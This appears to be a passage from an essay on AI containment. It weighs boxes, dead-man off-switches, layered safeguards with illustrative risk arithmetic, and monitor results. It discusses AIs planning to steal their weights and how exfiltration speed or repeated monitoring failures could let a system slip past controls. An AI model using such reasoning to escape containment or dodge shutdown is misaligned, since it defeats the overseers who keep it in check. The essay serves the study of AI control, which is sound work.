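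An escape attempt is also evidence that something is wrong, and a box lets people collect that evidence before anyone gets hurt. According to Arbital, operators who see such an attempt should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed. The evidence could also justify a pause. Without it, a company that wants to pause has to tell its investors that it is worried about something that hasn't happened.

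But companies can ignore evidence. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site complains that when developers saw AIs planning to steal their own weights, they found a reason to dismiss each case, either that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too contrived. Each reason may have been correct. But contrived tests are usually the only ones that are safe to run, so a company that discounts them all will have no evidence to act on until there is a real incident.

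Agreeing in advance on how to respond to an incident might help. The dead-switch post suggests that AI companies that would never accept annual government audits might accept an audit triggered automatically by a listed type of incident, particularly if they expect never to have one. Such promises appeal because they are easy to make, though a company could also try to get out of them later.

MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, also wants governments to prepare early for the worldwide halt it proposes. MIRI's *Summary* of its AI governance research considers four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, and finds the risk acceptable only if people build this broader off-switch and probably use it. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told Canadian parliamentarians, according to openparliament.ca, that building one "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development". Yudkowsky can support this and still be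 pessimistic about switching off a superintelligence, because the halt would come before one is built.

### Containment as incremental protection

Some people on AI safety forums argue that containment doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. They say a box that holds for three months gives people three more months, while a superintelligence with *nearly* the right goals could still be a catastrophe. They also think that enough handicaps can make up for a large difference in ability. An ordinary chess player will lose to a top program that starts without its queen, but may win if the program also starts without its rooks.

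The usual reply is that a superintelligence would find a way around the handicaps. Supporters mostly concede this and say the measures are meant for the AIs that come before it. The dead-switch post does both explicitly. It proposes a mechanical timer that cuts power to an AI's chips unless an operator resets it, say once a week, so that an AI that locked out its operators would still stop.

A week might be soon enough. At 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte weights file takes longer than that to leave, so the timer would always run out first. At 100 megabits per second the file is out within a day, and if the AI took over at a random moment in the week, the timer would beat it only about one time in eight. The post claims that nobody has to detect anything for the switch to work, which is true if the AI has locked everyone out. If it is misbehaving quietly, the operator will come in on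 Monday and reset the timer as usual. (A commenter also worried that a corrupt operator could threaten the AI with shutdown unless it did what he wanted.)

The case for these measures is stronger when several imperfect ones are combined. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists confinement as one of several protections, along with review boards that could prevent a launch, limits on self-improvement, and safe goals.

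Suppose a system has a 10% chance of misbehaving, the box then fails 20% of the time, and the off-switch fails 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that the system misbehaves and gets past both is 10% × 20% × 30% = 0.6%, compared with 10% without either.

They are unlikely to be independent, because the skills that get a system out of a box also help it to evade a shutdown. Suppose that in a fifth of misbehaving cases the system is capable enough to defeat both for certain, and that the failure rates above apply to the rest. The chance is then

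0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.025.

| Assumptions | Chance of misbehaviour that gets past everything |
|---|---|
| No box or switch | 0.100 |
| Box and switch, independent failures | 0.006 |
| Box and switch, a fifth of misbehaving systems defeat both | 0.025 |
| The same, with a box that fails half as often | 0.022 |
| The same, with misbehaviour half as likely | 0.012 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Allowing for very capable systems makes the risk about four times as high as simple multiplication gives, but that is still only a quarter of the risk without any protection. About 80% of the remaining risk comes from systems that can defeat every safeguard, so a better box hardly helps, while better alignment cuts the risk in half. The dilemma describes the extreme case in which *every* misbehaving system is that capable, where the risk returns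 to 0.1 and the box and the switch are useless.

Turchin's calculation uses about 30 measures, each of which fails 90% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But if one system in ten could defeat every measure, that chance would rise to about 14%, and adding another hundred measures couldn't bring it below 10%.

Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. The monitor therefore caught at least a fifth of the attacks on an average run. If the runs had been independent and all the attacks equally hard to spot, at most about four attacks would have escaped all ten runs. Because 20 did, repeating the same check helped much less than it would have under those assumptions. Combining layers that work in different ways, such as a monitor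 and a cap on outgoing traffic, should do better.

Turchin also warns that risk grows with use. An oracle with a one-in-10,000 chance of a disastrous error per question has about a 90% chance of answering 1,000 questions safely, and about a 37% chance of answering 10,000 safely. He therefore recommends using the most capable systems as rarely as possible, but AI companies generally make more money when their systems are used more.

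This is also the best way to understand Yampolskiy's remark about partial safety. If the chances in the table were annual, a world with no protection would have a 96% chance of disaster within 30 years, and a world with both layers would have a 53% chance. He is right that a 53% chance isn't safe, but the difference is still large, and it would be larger if people used some of those years to reduce the risk further.

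### When safety measures make things worse

A box that people trust too much could do more harm than good. Turchin compares it to a helmet that encourages its wearer to ride faster, because owners of an elaborate containment system may run experiments they would otherwise have thought reckless. He also expects a thorough system to cost billions of dollars and perhaps be obsolete by the time it is finished, and thinks the money might do more good elsewhere. The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* extends the complaint to safety research in general, on the grounds that nobody can solve the control problem.

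Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, turn this worry into a proper argument. Imagine a climber who is certain to fall, and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. Chalk would help her to climb higher, so giving it to her only makes the fall worse. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail badly at some point, and failures get worse as AI gets more powerful, then a measure that postpones the first failure makes it more destructive. (By failure they mean an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)

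Suppose the damage from a first failure doubles every year and boxing delays that failure by two years. The failure will then be four times as bad, but boxing is still worth it if the delay gives people more than a 75% chance of preventing the failure altogether. That chance is hard to reach if companies spend the two years building stronger systems, and much easier if they spend them on alignment or agree to stop.

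Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies and find problems with all of them. Optimists expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows, but safety depends on fallible people and devices, including the ones that cut the power. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, which causing damage does not. Others hope to learn from the first failure or make it less severe.

The argument seems to me to work better against boxes than against off-switches. A box can postpone a failure, but a switch that stops a system partway through causing harm can limit the damage. People can also use boxes in testing to cause small failures on purpose. If an agent breaks out of a weak sandbox into a stronger one, its developers can learn from the failure without anybody dying.

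Diverting effort from alignment is probably a smaller problem than making people overconfident. Most of the engineers who configure sandboxes and manage passwords would not otherwise be working on alignment, and companies need them anyway to keep out ordinary hackers. Overconfidence is harder to fix because it comes from the box's record of containing the AI.

### Whether dismissing boxing was a mistake

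Some people in the same forums now think the AI safety community persuaded itself to give up a useful precaution. They say that Yudkowsky argued persuasively in the 2000s that no box would hold a superintelligence, that people then stopped asking for boxes, and that nobody objected much when companies connected their models to the internet. Others agree that almost nobody expected a box to hold for long, but remember many people thinking it was still worth having for the extra months or years it might provide.

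The historical record doesn't fully support the complaint. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy asked for containment in 2016 and 2017, and the industry still gave its models more access. Yudkowsky and Soares blame money, because an AI that can read a customer's email is worth more than one that can't. A few more forum posts probably wouldn't have outweighed that incentive. Most of the changes that did come followed accidents, as when AISI stopped giving models internet access by default.

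Yampolskiy says AI companies now do roughly what he and his colleagues first suggested, such as running models on virtual machines and limiting who can interact with them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe companies as connecting their AIs to everything. Both accounts can be true, because an agent running in a virtual machine can still have the password to someone's inbox.

Measures that help with current AI systems can be worth asking for even if they wouldn't hold a superintelligence. A campaign could have achieved something without keeping AI off the internet, for example by asking companies to isolate their training runs or to tell each model where its sandbox ends. Such instructions worked well in Anthropic's sandbox tests and take almost no effort to add.
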